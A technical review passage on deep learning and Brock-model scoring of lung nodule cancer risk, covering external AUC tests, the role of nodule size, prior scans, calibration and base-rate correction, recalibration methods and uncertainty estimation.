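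That pooled analysis comes from Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues (2025), in *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*. They ran the Radboud network and the Brock model on the first scans of 4,146 participants, who had 180 malignant and 7,614 benign nodules. Neither model was trained on data from these trials.

| Nodules in the test | Cancers counted | Radboud network | Brock model |
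|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | diagnosed within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All sizes | diagnosed at any time during screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5–15 mm | diagnosed within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5–15 mm | diagnosed at any time during screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Size-matched | all 180 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

On nodules of all sizes, the network was barely better than a formula from 2013. Its advantage was larger on 5–15 mm nodules, and on size-matched nodules the formula did little better than chance. Both models did worse on cancers diagnosed later, which were often smaller or less distinctive on the first scan.

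Antonissen and colleagues also set each model's threshold just low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year. At that setting, the network classified 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, compared with 47.4% for the Brock model. The researchers could set the thresholds only because they already knew which nodules were malignant, and each threshold depends on the lowest-scoring cancer. In a new group of patients, some cancers would probably score below these thresholds.

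*Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes two cases in which the network and the Brock model disagreed. A 74-year-old man had a smooth 9.7 mm cancer outside the upper lobes. The Brock model estimated its cancer risk at 3.2% and the network at 32.3%. A 50-year-old woman had a benign 19 mm nodule, which the Brock model put at 32.7% and the network at 4.7%. The researchers picked these cases because the network did well on them, but they still illustrate a weakness of the Brock model. It scored the woman's nodule high mainly because the nodule was large, and none of the model's other inputs could have lowered the score much.

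### How much of the AUC comes from size

Most benign nodules are small, and cancers tend to be larger. Creamer, Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules*, followed 5,929 participants in a British screening study who had solid nodules on their first scan, 228 of whom had a nodule that proved malignant. Ranking participants by nodule diameter alone gave an AUC of 0.822, and ranking by volume gave 0.844. People whose largest nodule was under 6 mm had a cancer rate of 0.88%, about the same as people with no nodule (0.77%).

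Piskorski, Debic and colleagues (2025), in *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, tested a commercial network from Optellum on 422 nodules of 5 to 30 mm at a lung clinic in Heidelberg. The 105 malignant nodules averaged 14.9 mm in diameter and the 317 benign ones 8.7 mm.

| Diameter | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0 | 3 |
| over 5 to 7 mm | 2 | 120 |
| over 7 to 10 mm | 11 | 117 |
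| over 10 to 15 mm | 46 | 62 |
| over 15 to 30 mm | 46 | 15 |

These nodules form 105 × 317 = 33,285 malignant–benign pairs. The malignant nodule is in a larger size group in 79% of them, in the same group in 15% and in a smaller group in 6%. If each tie counts as half, ranking by size group alone gives an AUC of 0.87. On the same nodules, the Brock model reached 0.88 and the network 0.92. Ranking by size group therefore did about as well as the Brock model, and the network's AUC was about 0.05 higher than that of the size ranking.

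Size-matching removes the easy 79% of pairs and keeps those in which the two nodules are about equally large. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, the original test of the Radboud network, isolated this effect with two test sets from Danish screening data, each with 59 cancers. One set had randomly drawn benign nodules, and the other had benign nodules matched to the cancers by size. The network's AUC was 0.96 on the first and 0.86 on the second. The AUC of a group of thoracic radiologists fell from 0.90 to 0.82, so matching makes the task harder for people too. The radiologists in LUNA25 had a lower AUC than those Jacobs and colleagues tested in 2021 (0.70 against 0.917) at least partly because of the nodules they had to judge.

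Doctors already know how large a nodule is, so the size-matched AUC is the better measure of what a network can add to their judgment. But most nodules in a screening program are small and easy to dismiss, so the AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from the unmatched European data are closer to how well the network would sort all the nodules in such a program.

The LUNA25 winner's 0.78 is almost the same as the 0.79 that the Radboud network, from 2021, reached on size-matched nodules. The two test sets come from the same trials and probably share many nodules, but only LUNA25 excluded nodules over 15 mm. The similar scores may mean that newer methods have gained little on this task, or that a single scan does not contain much more information. The training data may also have limited both systems, since both learned from the National Lung Screening Trial.

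### Hospital patients and damaged lungs

Piskorski and colleagues studied whether lung damage makes a network less accurate, because emphysema or the scars of interstitial lung disease could hide a nodule's edge or look like one. Of their 297 patients, 136 had emphysema and 47 had interstitial lung disease.

| Group | Optellum network | Brock model |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Eligible for US screening | 0.93 | 0.88 |
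| Emphysema | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The network did about equally well in every group, but its lead over the Brock model was statistically significant only for all patients combined and for those eligible for screening. The result for interstitial lung disease is based on only eight malignant nodules, so a few more could easily change it. The researchers excluded ground-glass nodules, patients with more than five nodules and anyone with a recent cancer elsewhere in the body. None of the 71 nodules next to the chest wall or the fissures between the lobes was malignant, which probably made the task easier.

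Another study, *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025), found that the Median Technologies ensemble performed less well in patients with lung disease. Its AUC was 0.98 on 2,159 patients from the National Lung Screening Trial, the source of most of its training data, and 0.945 on 273 patients from elsewhere. In the second group, the AUC was 0.969 for American patients and 0.874 for French patients. The French patients all had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which includes emphysema, and the researchers attribute the lower AUC to the disease. However, 72% of the French patients' scans came from one manufacturer's machines, compared with 8% of the American ones, so the scanners may also have played a part.

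Li and his colleagues tested eight models on nine groups of patients. A model's performance could change considerably from one group to another, and no model did best in every group. The Tsinghua network, which they retrained on the National Lung Screening Trial, had an AUC of 0.75 on other patients from that trial and 0.66 on incidental nodules at Vanderbilt University's hospital. Sybil, the whole-scan model, had an AUC of 0.88 in the trial and 0.78 in Vanderbilt's screening program.

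Every model that Li's team could test did badly on 373 patients whose doctors had sent them for a biopsy through the airways. The AUCs ranged from 0.50 (chance) for the Brock model to 0.62 for Sybil. Doctors had already used size, spikes and smoking history to decide who needed a biopsy, so these features no longer separated the cancers from the rest. This selection has much the same effect as size-matching, but it removes several clues at once. These patients would also benefit most from a good score, since 38% of them had a biopsy for a benign nodule.

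Results can differ even between two tests on patients from the same trial. Bodard and colleagues report an AUC of 0.946 for the Tsinghua network on patients from the National Lung Screening Trial, far above Li's 0.75. They warn that their figure may be too high because some test patients may have been in the network's training data. They also left out cancers larger than 30 mm and pure ground-glass cancers. They counted only cancers diagnosed within a year of the scan, while Li's team counted those diagnosed within two years.

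### What an earlier scan adds

A 10 mm nodule that measured 7 mm a year ago has nearly tripled in volume. Its volume doubles about every 240 days, which is typical of a solid cancer. Another 10 mm nodule may not have changed in years. The two can look alike on today's scan, so doctors rely on the earlier scan to tell them apart.

*Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2023) describes a network trained on pairs of scans taken up to two years apart. The training data contained 10,508 nodules, 422 of them malignant. The developers tested the network on size-matched nodules from a Danish trial, with scans one year apart, and an Italian trial, with scans two years apart.

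| Test set | Malignant / benign | Brock model | Network, current scan only | Network, both scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trial | 43 / 86 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Italian trial | 42 / 84 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gain of 0.05 to 0.06 was statistically significant in both sets, although both were small. Li's results also suggest that earlier scans help in hospital patients. In a group of 131 patients whose benign and malignant nodules had similar sizes, a transformer that used several scans and the time between them had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the Tsinghua network and 0.61 for Sybil, which each used a single scan. On the screening trial's patients, though, the transformer had an AUC of 0.80 and Sybil 0.88, so earlier scans did not make up for every other difference between the models.

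Bodard and colleagues found no benefit from using the change between scans. Their ensemble had an AUC of 0.992 on nodules from the last scan before diagnosis, and 0.989 when they instead used the change in its score since the previous scan. But an AUC of 0.992 leaves almost no room for improvement, and they had not matched the nodules by size. They also calculated the change from two finished scores, whereas the Danish and Italian tests used a network trained to compare the scans directly.

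The ensemble's score also separated the nodules better than any measure of growth. Ranking them by volume gained gave an AUC of 0.969, and ranking them by percentage growth gave 0.924. Volume gained probably did better because it also depends on the nodule's initial size. A 5 mm nodule that doubles in volume gains about 65 mm³, while a 15 mm nodule whose volume grows by a quarter gains about 440 mm³.

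Earlier scans seem to help less with small cell lung cancer, which spreads quickly and is often advanced when it is first found. For incidental nodules at Vanderbilt, the transformer had an AUC of 0.67 for small cell and 0.76 for other lung cancers. The LUNA25 radiologists saw only first screening scans, so they would not have had earlier scans in practice either. In Ardila's comparison, however, radiologists matched the system when they had the earlier scan, so its lead over radiologists with only one scan partly reflects the researchers' decision to withhold the earlier one.

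### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC ignores the size of the scores, so it can stay the same even when the scores change enough to alter many decisions. Optellum's software puts each nodule into one of ten categories, with cancer risks from 0.2% to 93%. Piskorski and colleagues classed the top three as high risk, in line with the 65% threshold for surgery, and these contained 79 of the 105 malignant nodules. Halving all ten risks would leave the AUC in Heidelberg at 0.92, but the highest possible score would be 46.5%, and no cancer would reach the threshold.

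The Brock model had a similar problem in the same study. Its AUC of 0.88 was not far below the network's, but its scores averaged 11.8% when a quarter of the nodules were malignant. It scored only one of the 105 cancers above 65%, which Piskorski and colleagues report as a large advantage in sensitivity for the network, 75% against 1%.

Most of that advantage disappears if each model has a threshold suited to its own scale. With a cut-off of 15%, the Brock model flags 74 malignant and 38 benign nodules, while the network's high-risk categories contain 79 malignant and 37 benign nodules.

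## Does a 25 percent score mean a one-in-four chance of cancer?

A 25% score is calibrated if about one in four of the nodules that get it turn out to be cancer. A hospital can use an uncalibrated score by choosing a threshold that suits the model's scale, but a doctor needs a calibrated score to tell a patient the risk or to enter it into the Herder model.

### Measuring calibration

A calibration curve checks the scores across their whole range. Researchers sort nodules into bins by score and, for each bin, plot the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of nodules that proved malignant on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low.

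Suppose a model scores ten nodules, two of which are cancer.

| Score | Nodules | Cancers | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 10 points |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 7 points |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 30 points |

All three points lie below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of nodules in each bin:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.13

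The Brier score, which is calculated without bins, is the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for cancer and 0 for a benign nodule. The cancer scored at 80% adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the sum, and the benign nodule scored at 80% adds 0.64. The average over all ten nodules is 0.141. Like log loss, the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes, but no single nodule can add more than 1 to the sum.

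Replacing each score with the observed cancer rate in its bin (0%, 33% and 50%) would lower the Brier score by 0.024, to 0.117, without changing the order of the bins. That 0.024 is due to poor calibration, and the rest of the score depends on how well the bins separate cancers from benign nodules.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that gives all ten nodules a score of 20% has an ECE of zero, because two of the ten are cancer, but its scores don't separate the cancers from the benign nodules. Its Brier score is 0.16, worse than the miscalibrated model's.

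The ECE can also be low despite large errors when cancer is rare. Suppose 95% of a hospital's nodules score 2% and 0.9% of those are cancer, while the other 5% score 25% and 5% of those are cancer. The ECE is only 0.02, yet the scores that would lead to a PET scan are five times the actual cancer rate. The Brier score has a similar weakness. At a base rate of 1.1%, a model that gives every nodule a score of 1.1% gets a Brier score of 0.011, so a low Brier score alone is little evidence that a model is good.

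### A screening network on hospital patients

Dinnessen and colleagues tested whether the Radboud network, which was trained only on screening scans, gives accurate probabilities for incidental nodules. For malignant nodules, they used patients whom the Dutch cancer registry listed with stage 1 lung cancer between 2010 and 2019. A radiologist with more than 20 years' experience located each tumor on a scan from the two years before the diagnosis. For benign nodules, they used software to find mentions of nodules in radiology reports from 2016 and 2017, and kept patients with no registered cancer.

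The study included only solid and part-solid nodules of 5 to 15 mm, the kind for which guidelines recommend a repeat scan. It excluded plainly benign nodules, such as calcified ones, and patients with an earlier cancer or advanced lung scarring. The final set had 49 malignant nodules from 48 patients and 359 benign ones from 203 patients.

The network ranked these nodules well, with an AUC of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.93). The Brock model's AUC was 0.86, and the difference could be due to chance. On 47 malignant and 47 benign solid nodules of similar size, the network's AUC was 0.78 and the Brock model's was 0.58. With the network's threshold at 17% and the Brock model's at 10%, both had a specificity of 92%, but the network caught 28 of the 49 cancers and the Brock model caught 24.

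The calibration test needed a realistic share of cancers. In the collected set, 12% of nodules were malignant, but only because the researchers had gathered cancers from ten years and benign nodules from two. Among 5–15 mm nodules at two Dutch hospitals, including the one in the study, the rate of stage 1 lung cancer was 1.1% (68 of 6,301). To match that rate, Dinnessen and colleagues drew repeatedly from their benign nodules until they had 4,406 alongside the 49 cancers, so each benign nodule appeared about 12 times on average.

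On this simulated population, the network's scores were too high in every bin. In the bin where they averaged 25%, about 5% of nodules were cancerous. The observed cancer rate rose steadily with the score up to about 35% and peaked at a score of 45%, but that bin held only eight nodules. No nodule scored above 70%.

The resampling determined whether the scores looked too high or too low. A 5% cancer rate in the simulated population corresponds to roughly 40% in the original 408 nodules, because the original set had only a twelfth as many benign ones. Measured on the original set, the same 25% scores would have looked too low.

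The 5% figure is also imprecise. If the bin held ten cancers, it would have held only about 16 different benign nodules, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Dinnessen and colleagues warn that resampling exaggerates any bias in how they selected the nodules, and call for a test on a larger representative group. Even with that imprecision, the observed rate was well below 25%.

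### Correcting for the base rate

A change in the base rate explains most of this error. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of cancer after a scan equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a scan is among cancers than among benign nodules:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

Of the Radboud network's 16,077 training nodules, 1,249 (7.8%) were malignant, so the odds of cancer before the scan were 1,249 / 14,828 = 0.084. A score of 25% corresponds to odds of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333. The likelihood ratio is 0.333 / 0.084, or about 4, so the nodule's appearance raises the odds of cancer about fourfold.

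In the Dutch hospitals, the odds before the scan were 68 / 6,233 = 0.011. Multiplying by the same likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.043, or a probability of 4.1%, close to the 5% that Dinnessen and colleagues observed.

The same calculation turns a score of 10% into 1.4%, 50% into 11.5% and 70% into 23%. A true risk of 10%, the British threshold for a PET-CT, corresponds to a score of 46%. A doctor who instead worked up every nodule with a score just over 10% would do about 70 needless work-ups for each cancer found.

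The Brock model probably also overestimated risk in this population. At the 1.1% base rate, only about 6% of the nodules it scores at 10% or more would be cancer.

### What the correction assumes

The correction is exact only if cancers and benign nodules each look the same in both populations and only the proportion of cancers differs. If the hospital's base rate were lower only because its nodules were smaller, the correction would make the scores too low, because the network already gives small nodules low scores.

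Nodule size does not seem to be the reason, because the two sets had similar median diameters. In the training set, the medians were 12.1 mm for malignant nodules and 6.0 mm for benign ones (de Haas, 2024, *Exploring the Relevance of Full Lung CT Scans in Deep Learning*). In the hospital set, they were 11.4 mm and 6.4 mm. The sets do differ in nodule type: 23% of the training nodules were ground-glass, while the hospital set had none. Among the solid and part-solid training nodules, 9.1% were malignant. Starting the correction from that rate instead of 7.8% would lower the corrected risk from 4.1% to 3.5%.

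Dinnessen and colleagues also suggest that larger nodules are often cancer in a screening program, while many nodules of the same size in a hospital are infections. If so, a nodule's appearance would be weaker evidence of cancer in hospital patients, and the true rate would be below the corrected 4.1%. The observed rate was higher, at 5%, but the bin has too few nodules to rule this out.

The 1.1% base rate counts only stage 1 cancers. If including all stages raised it to 2%, the corrected risk for a 25% score would be about 7.5%, and the simulated rate would rise to about 9%.

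The correction also works only if training preserved the real share of cancers. Many developers change that share on purpose, because a network trained mostly on benign nodules can reach a low loss by calling almost everything benign. Tushar and Lo trained one of their classifiers on 4,745 nodules, 352 of them malignant, and weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, so mistakes on cancers counted about 12 times as much as mistakes on benign nodules. A network trained this way scores nodules as if half of them were cancer, and a nodule with a true risk of 7.4% gets a score of about 50%. A score of 25% would mean a risk of about 2.6% among similar screening nodules and 0.4% in the Dutch hospitals.

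The Radboud network's developers probably did not give cancers extra weight in training. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* describes ordinary log loss and mentions no such weighting. The hospital result also suggests this, since weighted training would have led to a cancer rate of about 0.4% in the 25% bin, far below the 5% observed. The developers split the data into ten parts and trained a 2D and a 3D network for each split, leaving out a different part each time. The final score is the average of the 20 networks' scores.

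The developers had already rescaled the output with Platt scaling. According to Grand Challenge, the software returns both the raw output and the rescaled risk for each nodule. Dinnessen and colleagues do not state which of the two they analyzed. The base-rate correction applies to the rescaled risk if the developers fitted the scaling to the screening trial's nodules, and to the raw output if training left it well calibrated on those nodules. In either case, the 25% refers to a population in which 7.8% of nodules are cancer, so the developers' calibration could not account for the change of setting.

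Larger datasets of the same kind would not help either, because the base rate would stay at about 7.8%. The training nodules came from 33 sites and 22 scanner models, but all were from heavy smokers in a single screening trial. RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data* (July 2026) reports that the same network performed just as well when trained on 80% of these nodules.

### How far base rates vary

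The base rate can depend as much on which nodules researchers include as on the patients. After Tripodi and colleagues filtered LIDC-IDRI, 47% of the remaining nodules counted as malignant. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) excluded only nodules with an average rating of exactly 3, and 342 of the remaining 1,407 (24%) counted as malignant. A network trained on the first set would give higher scores than one trained on the second, even though both sets come from the same scans.

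The share of malignant nodules varies just as much among hospital sets. Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, tested the Radboud network on 374 nodules from a Dutch academic hospital, of which 207 (55%) were malignant. This is not the hospital's true cancer rate. De Haas, who used the same set, explains that it combined the cancer patients with a random sample of benign nodules.

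A 25% score from the Radboud network means that the scan makes the odds of cancer four times as high. The table applies Bayes' theorem to one nodule with that score.

| Population | Share malignant | Risk for the same scan |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch academic hospital, selected nodules | 55% | 83% |
| LIDC-IDRI, clearly rated nodules | 47% | 78% |
| Data Science Bowl, patients | 26–30% | 58–63% |
| LIDC-IDRI, all but average rating 3 | 24% | 56% |
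| LUNA25 public nodules | 9.0% | 28% |
| Radboud network's training nodules | 7.8% | 25% |
| Danish screening trial | 7.4% | 24% |
| Two Dutch hospitals, nodules of 5–15 mm | 1.1% | 4% |

The rows do not all count the same thing. In LIDC-IDRI, "malignant" means a radiologist's opinion, and the Data Science Bowl counted patients instead of nodules. But a network still learns the base rate of its training set, and its scores reflect that rate.

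The Tsinghua network was trained on patients of whom 26% had cancer, so a score of 25% is slightly below the base rate and is weak evidence against cancer. In a screening program where 1% of participants have cancer, the same score would mean a risk of just under 1%. Ozdemir and colleagues report that the Draper system's scores can be interpreted as true probabilities, but they showed this on competition data, so it holds for groups with a similar share of cancers and not for a screening program.

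Competitions give developers little reason to check calibration. In LUNA25's *Task for AI*, the organizers ask teams for a risk score like the Brock model's, but they chose the winner by AUC, so a system could win with scores on any scale.

### A hospital where the scores were too low

Sybil and Brock model scores were wrong in the other direction at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* followed 301 patients there whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months. Within a median of about 19 months, doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 62 (20.6%).

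Neither model ranked these patients well. Sybil's one-year risk had an AUC of 0.67 (0.60 to 0.74), and the Brock score had an AUC of 0.68 (0.60 to 0.76). The researchers had excluded both nodules that looked plainly benign and large or fast-growing ones that were very likely cancer, so the remaining cases were hard. Sybil was trained on scans without injected contrast, but this explains little of its result, because its AUC was still 0.68 among the 121 patients scanned without contrast.

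Sybil underestimated risk when its scores were low and overestimated it when they were high. One in five patients in the group had cancer, but the median one-year risk Sybil predicted was 3.1% for those patients and 1.1% for the others. These predictions may be low partly because many of the cancers were diagnosed after the one year that the score covers. The median time from detecting the persistent nodule to diagnosing the cancer was 489 days.

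The Brock model's scores were mostly too low. Of the 183 patients who scored below 10%, 24 (13%) had cancer. Of the 118 who scored 10% or more, 38 (32%) did.

The base-rate correction that worked for the Dutch hospitals fails for the Texas patients. McWilliams and colleagues fitted the Brock model to 7,008 nodules, 1.5% of them malignant. Rescaling from 1.5% to the Texas rate of 20.6% multiplies the odds by about 17 and turns a score of 5% into about 47%, far above the 13% cancer rate among patients who scored below 10%. Two-thirds of the Texas patients had nodules of at least 10 mm, whereas nodules in the Brock data averaged 4.1 mm. The formula already gives large nodules a higher risk, so the rescaling counts their size twice. It also mixes two kinds of rate, since the 1.5% is per nodule and the 20.6% is per patient.

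A hospital therefore can't correct a score using a published base rate alone. It also needs to know why its base rate differs, or to check the scores against its own patients' outcomes.

### Repairing the scores

Most repairs work on the logit s, the logarithm of the odds.

| Repair | New logit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | s / T | pulls scores toward 50% or pushes them away from it |
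| Intercept shift | s + a | multiplies all odds by the same factor |
| Platt scaling | a + b × s | does both |
| Isotonic regression | any curve that never falls | corrects errors of any shape |
| Refitting the model | new weights | can also change the ranking |

Temperature scaling is popular because neural networks are often overconfident, giving scores too close to 0 or 100%. It divides the network's raw output by a number T before converting it to a score, and a T above 1 makes the scores more moderate. Tripodi and colleagues choose T on validation nodules after training, separately from their use of uncertainty during training. Their data suit the method because 47% of the nodules are malignant and the validation and test nodules come from the same collection.

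Temperature scaling, which divides a score's logit by a constant T, can't correct scores for a different base rate. A score of 50% has a logit of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever T is. Turning 25% into 4% would require a T of 0.35, which would also turn 70% into 92%. At a base rate of 1.1%, 70% should become 23%.

An intercept shift corrects for a difference in base rate. Going from 7.8% to 1.1% means adding a = ln(0.011 / 0.084), or about −2.0, to every logit. If both base rates are known and only the proportions of cancerous and benign nodules differ, a hospital needs no local cases to calculate the shift. Otherwise, it can estimate the shift from its own nodules, and the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of cancers among them. The standard error is at least 1 divided by the square root of that number.

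| Cancers in the local set | Nodules needed at a 1.1% base rate | Range for a true 4% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 900 | 2–7% |
| 50 | about 4,500 | 3–5% |
| 100 | about 9,100 | 3.3–4.8% |

These ranges are best cases, and each nodule needs a tissue diagnosis or years of follow-up. Ten cancers are still enough to show that 25% is far too high.

Correcting Sybil's errors at MD Anderson also requires changing the slope. A shift that raised its low scores would also raise the high ones, which were already too high. Platt scaling with b below 1 can raise the low scores and lower the high ones. With a = −0.2 and b = 0.3, for example, a score of 1.1% becomes 17.5% and a score of 60% becomes 48%. Estimating b requires nodules with a wide range of scores, and a hospital may have few at the high end, as in Dinnessen's test, which had none above 70%.

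Platt scaling is still common. Grand Challenge's *AITO-PETCT-MP*, a research model from April 2026, averages the scores that five 3D networks give nodules on PET/CT scans from the Radboud hospital, then applies Platt scaling to the result. Its risk estimates presumably fit patients whose doctors there ordered a PET scan. Cancer is far more common in that group than among people with incidental nodules in general.

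Sybil's developers used isotonic regression, which replaces the raw scores with observed cancer rates in steps that never fall as the score rises. It can follow any pattern of errors within that limit, but it is also more likely to follow chance patterns, because each step rests on only some of the cases. None of these methods can make Sybil or the Brock model rank the Texas patients better, since shifts and slopes leave the order unchanged and isotonic regression can only create ties.

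Refitting can improve the ranking but takes more data. The MD Anderson researchers fitted a new logistic regression with the Brock model's inputs to 70% of their patients, so they had about 43 cancers from which to estimate about ten coefficients. On the other 30%, the AUC was 0.73 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.86). The original model's 0.68 is well within that interval, so the refitted model may be no better.

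Retraining a whole network takes even more data. In the study that RSNA reported, the Radboud design performed nearly as well as 11 clinicians when trained on 20% of its data. That 20% was about 3,200 nodules, including about 250 cancers if the proportion of cancers stayed the same. A hospital where 1.1% of nodules are malignant would need about 23,000 nodules to collect 250 cancers.

For most hospitals, the practical way to recalibrate the scores is an intercept shift or Platt scaling, followed by a check on later patients. Grand Challenge's page for the Radboud network advises users to test the network on past and future patients from their own population before relying on it.

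### Small errors across several nodules

The noisy-OR can compound calibration errors across a patient's nodules. Suppose a patient has five nodules, each with a true risk of 1%. The patient's true risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5%. If the network overestimates each nodule's risk by three percentage points, scoring it at 4%, the patient's estimated risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%, which is enough to cross a 10% threshold.

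A wrong base rate pushes every score in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out as random errors would. Taking the highest nodule score instead would leave the error at three points. *Fairness Evaluation* did this to get a scan-level risk from the Radboud network and the Brock model.

Training a network through the noisy-OR on patient labels, as with the Tsinghua network, adjusts its nodule scores until the combined risk is right on average for the training patients. If someone adds a noisy-OR afterwards to a network trained on single nodules, such as the Radboud network, the combined risk is less reliable because the scores were never adjusted in this way.

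It also matters whether the scores are corrected before or after they are combined, especially when they are high. Multiplying the odds of the combined 18% by the same factor gives 5.2%, almost the same as correcting each nodule first. But five nodules at 40% give a combined risk of 92%, and correcting that total gives 74%, while correcting each nodule before combining them gives 53%. If the hospital's base rate is a rate per nodule, the correction should be applied to each nodule's score before the noisy-OR.

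## Can a network tell when its score is unreliable?

A network's scores can be well calibrated as a group even when some are far less reliable than others. A nodule may resemble thousands in the training data or belong to a type that appeared there only twice. If the software also measured its own uncertainty, doctors could rely on the scores with low uncertainty and examine the other cases themselves.

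### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A score can be near 50% for two reasons. Benign and malignant nodules that look like this one may be equally common, so the scan does not show which kind it is. This is data uncertainty, and more training cases would not remove it. Alternatively, the training data may contain too few similar nodules to determine the network's weights. This is model uncertainty, and it shrinks as developers add more representative cases.

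A single score can't separate these two kinds of uncertainty, but several scores for the same nodule can. Developers get them by running several networks, or several altered versions of one network. Suppose two runs both give one nodule 50%, but give another nodule 5% and 95%. Both nodules average 50%, but the runs disagree only about the second.

Entropy puts a number on this uncertainty. For a score p, it is:

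H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 for a score of 0 or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. If T runs give the scores p₁ to p_T, with an average of p̄, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T) + disagreement

The average entropy of the individual scores measures data uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total uncertainty gives the model uncertainty, which is zero when every run gives the same score.

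| Scores from two runs | Average | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% and 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 5% and 15% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Disagreement between training runs reveals a gap in the training data only if the gap affects the runs differently. Networks trained on the same scans can all give the same wrong score. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) reports shared errors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Four of these models all missed the same nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent.

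### Getting several scores for one nodule

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values in a layer to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network on the same scan many times, with different values set to zero each time. The average of the scores becomes the final risk score, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

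Tripodi and colleagues use 20 runs and measure the spread by adding the variances of the two class probabilities:

u = √(Var(p_benign) + Var(p_malignant))

The two variances are equal because the two class probabilities add up to 1, so u is √2 times the standard deviation of the cancer score. If half the runs give 5% and half give 95%, the standard deviation is 0.45 and u is 0.64. The networks have a single dropout layer, just before the final classification step, so all 20 runs use the same features. If the earlier layers miss a sign of cancer, it is absent from every run.

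A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks can differ in every layer, but developers must train and store each one. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a study of head and neck cancer, used ten networks for its ensemble and 50 runs for dropout. It also evaluated test-time augmentation, which runs one network on 50 rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the same scan. This shows how much the score depends on irrelevant details such as the scan's orientation.

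### Evidence from a single run

An evidential network computes its uncertainty in one run. Its last layer outputs two numbers, e_B and e_M, which cannot be negative and stand for the evidence that the nodule is benign or malignant. The network then calculates:

α_B = e_B + 1 and α_M = e_M + 1

S = α_B + α_M

risk = α_M / S

uncertainty = 2 / S

The two α values define a Dirichlet distribution. With two possible diagnoses, this is a curve over cancer risks p from 0 to 100%, and its height is proportional to p^(α_M − 1) × (1 − p)^(α_B − 1). If the network outputs no evidence for either diagnosis, S is 2, the risk is 50%, the uncertainty is 1 and the curve is flat. If it outputs 49 units of evidence for each diagnosis, S is 100 and the risk is still 50%, but the uncertainty is 0.02 and the curve is a narrow peak around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, compared with 29 for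 the flat curve.

Training penalizes the squared error of the risk, the variance of the curve, and evidence that the labels do not support. The size of a unit of evidence depends on how developers balance these penalties, and the units are not counts of similar nodules. Tripodi and colleagues had to tune the strength of the evidence penalty separately for each network design, between 0.03 and 0.3, and smaller networks generally needed a stronger penalty to keep the evidence from collapsing.

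A network's uncertainty can also determine which parts of a scan get closer analysis. *UGPL* (Venkatraman, Pavan Kumar S and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that maps uncertainty across a CT image, cuts out the most uncertain regions and sends them to a second network.

### Referring the least certain patients

The Draper system combines dropout with an ensemble. Ozdemir and colleagues trained five copies of the network that scores patients, each on a different division of the training data, and ran each copy with dropout switched on. They also used dropout in the network that scores how likely each candidate is to be a nodule.

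The network was overconfident without dropout. Adding dropout improved the calibration of its nodule scores, which then matched the observed frequencies on LUNA16. Averaging scores across runs helps because it pulls extreme scores toward the middle when the runs disagree.

The gain for cancer scores was smaller. The best single network was not systematically overconfident, but the combined scores were more evenly calibrated over the whole range. Ozdemir and colleagues compared a single network without dropout to five networks with it, so their test can't separate the effect of dropout from the effect of combining networks. They expected a larger benefit for unfamiliar scanners and patients but did not test this.

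They then simulated a workflow in which the system refers the patients with the highest entropy to a radiologist and scores the rest. On the competition's test patients, the AUC for the remaining patients rose from 0.87 to at most 0.885 as the share of referrals grew, then fell. The gain of 0.015 is small for a test with 153 cancer patients.

The AUC fell because the detector had missed the tumors of some cancer patients, who then received scores close to zero. A score of 1% has an entropy of only 0.08, so the system does not refer such a patient at any practical referral rate. The ensemble does not help, because all five networks receive the same candidates from the detector, and the tumor is not among them.

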